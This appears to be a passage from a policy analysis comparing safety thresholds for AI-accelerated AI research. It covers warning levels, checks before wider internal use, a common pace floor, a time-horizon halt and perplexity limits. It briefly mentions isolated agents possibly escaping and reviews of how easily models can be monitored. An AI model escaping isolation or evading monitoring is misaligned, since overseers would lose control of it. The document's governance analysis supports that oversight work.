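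Outsiders find it harder to judge such a forecast in time. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A forecast based on that version would have started too low. Anthropic's redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. In his 5 November response, which ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish in the coming weeks its own analysis of the pace, including its position under the Responsible Scaling Policy. If companies regularly published forecasts with numbers and dates, outsiders could at least learn over time whether those forecasts tended to be too low.

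### A check before use grows

A developer can require a check each time its staff are about to give a model a much larger share of the research. The developer doesn't have to predict when this will happen, because its own staff decide. The check can cover the model's ability, the safeguards already in place and the effects of the previous increase.

In the invented laboratory, such checks can also show that the test was wrong. In month 5, the staff give the model 80% of the work it can do, and the laboratory runs at 1.76 times its old speed, above the maximum of 1.67 that the test implied. The laboratory can therefore stop at 80%, retest the model and strengthen its safeguards before the speed reaches 2. This assumes that it can measure its speed to within about 5%. METR's estimate for Anthropic was much less precise, so a real laboratory might not notice the discrepancy until much later.

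The rule also has to define what counts as a large increase. If it covered only increases of at least 25 percentage points in a month, it would never apply to the hypothetical laboratory, even though adoption there more than triples in seven months. Counting the total increase since the last check would avoid this problem.

OpenAI uses part of this design. An OpenAI document dated 18 November, described by the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, requires a safety review before a model moves from isolated research use to ordinary internal use, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. The review includes tests of whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it.

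However, the review happens at one transition and isn't repeated as use grows. Much research can also happen before the review. OpenAI's example of work at the isolated stage is a group of 10,000 agents that it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Isolation makes it harder for such agents to escape, but it wouldn't stop them from speeding up AI research if OpenAI gave them that task instead. Google requires a safety case before high-risk internal deployment, but only for a model that has already reached a critical level.

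Anthropic's 14-day waiting period only imposes a delay, since the model doesn't have to pass any test before the period ends. It applies to each model that advances the frontier, with an exemption for work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. This can be hard to decide. For example, a tool that finds errors in training runs might make the next model both safer and more capable. An embedded evaluator could check how Anthropic classifies such projects.

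In the invented laboratory, a 14-day or 90-day wait would postpone the doubling by the same length of time. Only the 90-day wait, the upper end of Amodei's recommendation, would be long enough to finish safeguards that take ten weeks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a qualified agency to be able to extend the wait, which would make it more like a check. He also proposes that companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and that regulators be able to block such uses. These are proposals for legislation, whereas Amodei presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

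### Comparing the firing times

The table assumes that the hypothetical laboratory can measure its speed each month. In practice, it might have to wait for a successor's scores, which would delay the observation from month 8 to month 12.

| Rule | With an accurate test | With the flawed test | In force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either estimated potential or observed speed reaches 2 | Month 0 | Month 8 | OpenAI and Anthropic have either-or rules, but with much more demanding tests |
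| Warning at a potential of 1.5, full safeguards at an observed speed of 2 | Preparation in month 0, full safeguards in month 8 | The same | Partly, at Google and OpenAI |
| Forecast that speed will reach 2 within six months | During the first month | Never | Anthropic, without a stated period |
| Check before each increase in use | Ability known in month 0, before use grows | Error visible in month 5 | Partly, at OpenAI and Google |

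The early warning is the only rule here whose timing doesn't depend on which test the laboratory has, partly because the example's warning level happens to be low enough for the flawed test to trigger it. The check before each increase is also fairly robust, and unlike the warning, it lets the laboratory stop before the acceleration happens. The two would work well together, with the laboratory starting preparations at the warning and using the checks to decide whether those preparations are far enough along for wider use.

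METR's figures for Anthropic also illustrate the value of a lower warning level. METR's interval for the observed pace is 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the pace had doubled. But the whole interval is at or above 1.5, so a company with a warning level of 1.5 times the old pace could have started preparing without settling that disagreement.

### A common floor of five times the trend

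The whole interval lies below 5, the factor that Anterola and colleagues propose as a common minimum for all developers. They want every company to accept this minimum and measure it the same way, but each could set a stricter threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues for this approach because a company that adopts a weak or unverifiable threshold puts pressure on its competitors to weaken theirs.

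That concern is realistic because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A common floor would limit these adjustments.

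The number comes from OpenAI's Critical level, with "several months" taken to mean three. A pace that high for that long would plausibly satisfy Anthropic's and Google's wording too. So, at least on pace, a company that accepted the floor would not be accepting anything stricter than its existing policy.

The agreement is looser than this suggests. Google and Anthropic also tie the acceleration to the use of AI, and OpenAI could argue that "several" means more than three. Google gives no number, so other speedup multiples could fit its wording just as well.

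The floor will come late because it has to be acceptable to the company with the most permissive pace threshold. The hypothetical laboratory, whose speed never exceeds 2.17, would never reach it. A real company would have made 15 months' worth of progress in the three months before reaching the floor. The floor could catch a developer that had ignored every earlier sign, but it would be a poor signal to start preparing.

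The method of measurement is more useful than the number because it works with any factor. At a factor of 2, however, Claude Mythos Preview's 2.66 would have crossed the threshold, although AI had probably not caused most of that jump. This suggests setting two common levels, perhaps with an outside review at 2 and much stronger measures at 5. Third parties could make the comparison now, but enforcement would need a body with the power to audit companies and impose consequences.

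### Halting at a two-month time horizon

The May 2026 critique of OpenAI's Critical threshold proposes a different kind of common limit. Developers would halt when a model's time horizon at a 50% success rate reaches two months on METR's measure. An independent body would decide whether a model had reached the limit. The limit is two months because a good researcher might need about that long, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept.

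A limit of this kind has the advantage of applying before anyone has used a model for research, because it depends on what the model can do. It also needs no baseline rate of progress or estimate of how much AI contributed to it, and everyone knows the limit in advance.

Nobody can currently measure a two-month horizon. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, and METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. One of METR's confidence intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, so on that analysis the model might have been far below the limit or far above it.

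Longer tasks would help, but calibrating them takes a lot of work because METR's measure depends on how long skilled people take to complete them. If three people each attempted 20 two-month tasks, they would need ten years of working time in total. Some of the tasks might be out of date before the people finished them.

The amount of time left is also uncertain. The proposal assumes that the horizon doubles about every three and a half months, and the hope is for roughly two years of preparation. If a two-month horizon means two months of working time (about 350 hours), the horizon would reach it from 16 hours in about four and a half doublings, or sixteen months. It would take about two years only if two months means every hour on the calendar.

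A two-month horizon might also be a poor measure of the ability that the proposal is meant to detect. METR's estimate comes mostly from software tasks with a definite solution. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering for a research paper but lacked the judgement for good research. A model could therefore reach two months on software well before it could write a good paper, and the halt would then come earlier than its stated purpose requires. An early halt might not be a bad thing if the danger depends on how much AI speeds up engineering. But a halt is a severe response, and the proposal acknowledges that the two-month threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

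A more practical version would tie milder safeguards to a shorter time horizon that METR can measure. But the best models have already reached the upper end of the range METR can measure, so such a threshold would mostly require preparations now.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal starts from a measure that doesn't run out of difficult tasks in the same way. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and companies usually report its logarithm:

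log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × sum of ln *p*

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score about 0.69.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they have achieved a specific improvement in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

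Eight days later, Altman and Brockman endorsed the general idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would use perplexity alongside other evaluations and base the conditions for passing the first limit on how well people can monitor the models. Neither post sets a value for that limit, so the proposal would not yet stop anyone.

Pachocki argues for acting on ability because research might speed up very suddenly. After OpenAI upgraded to the model that scored 0.76, solutions to open mathematical problems arrived one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in 2027 with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Safety research would probably not keep up. If he is right, a company that waited for several months of observed acceleration could make many of the discoveries before its safeguards were ready. He recognises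 that the comparison isn't exact, because AI research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, and experiments take time and chips.

A limit on perplexity would also apply regardless of what caused the progress. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its scores in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation. A rule that required AI to be the main cause would not cover that improvement.

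The weaknesses are serious, and Pachocki lists several. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's published scores come from its private code, and InfoCom points out that outsiders can't verify them. A neutral body could reduce both problems by testing every model on the same secret text and scoring predictions per character, since companies divide text into tokens differently.

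Progress outside pretraining would be harder to account for. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from models that reason step by step. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly better than GPT-4's score, it would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A binding limit would also encourage companies to stop pretraining just short of it and focus on later stages.

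Other researchers had mixed reactions to the proposal. Some welcomed the data. A METR employee, speaking for himself, thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artefact. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief doubted that scores from different laboratories were directly comparable.

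Yudkowsky's objection matters most for choosing the limit. Pachocki agrees that earlier models' abilities were not predictable from their scores. He adds that equal improvements may mean larger leaps in ability as scores approach the best possible value, which is unknown. Developers would therefore have to leave a wide margin or use smaller and smaller steps between limits. Requiring developers to show that people can monitor a model before going further is easier to defend and doesn't depend on perplexity. Developers could attach the same condition to a research test or to the check before a large increase in internal use.
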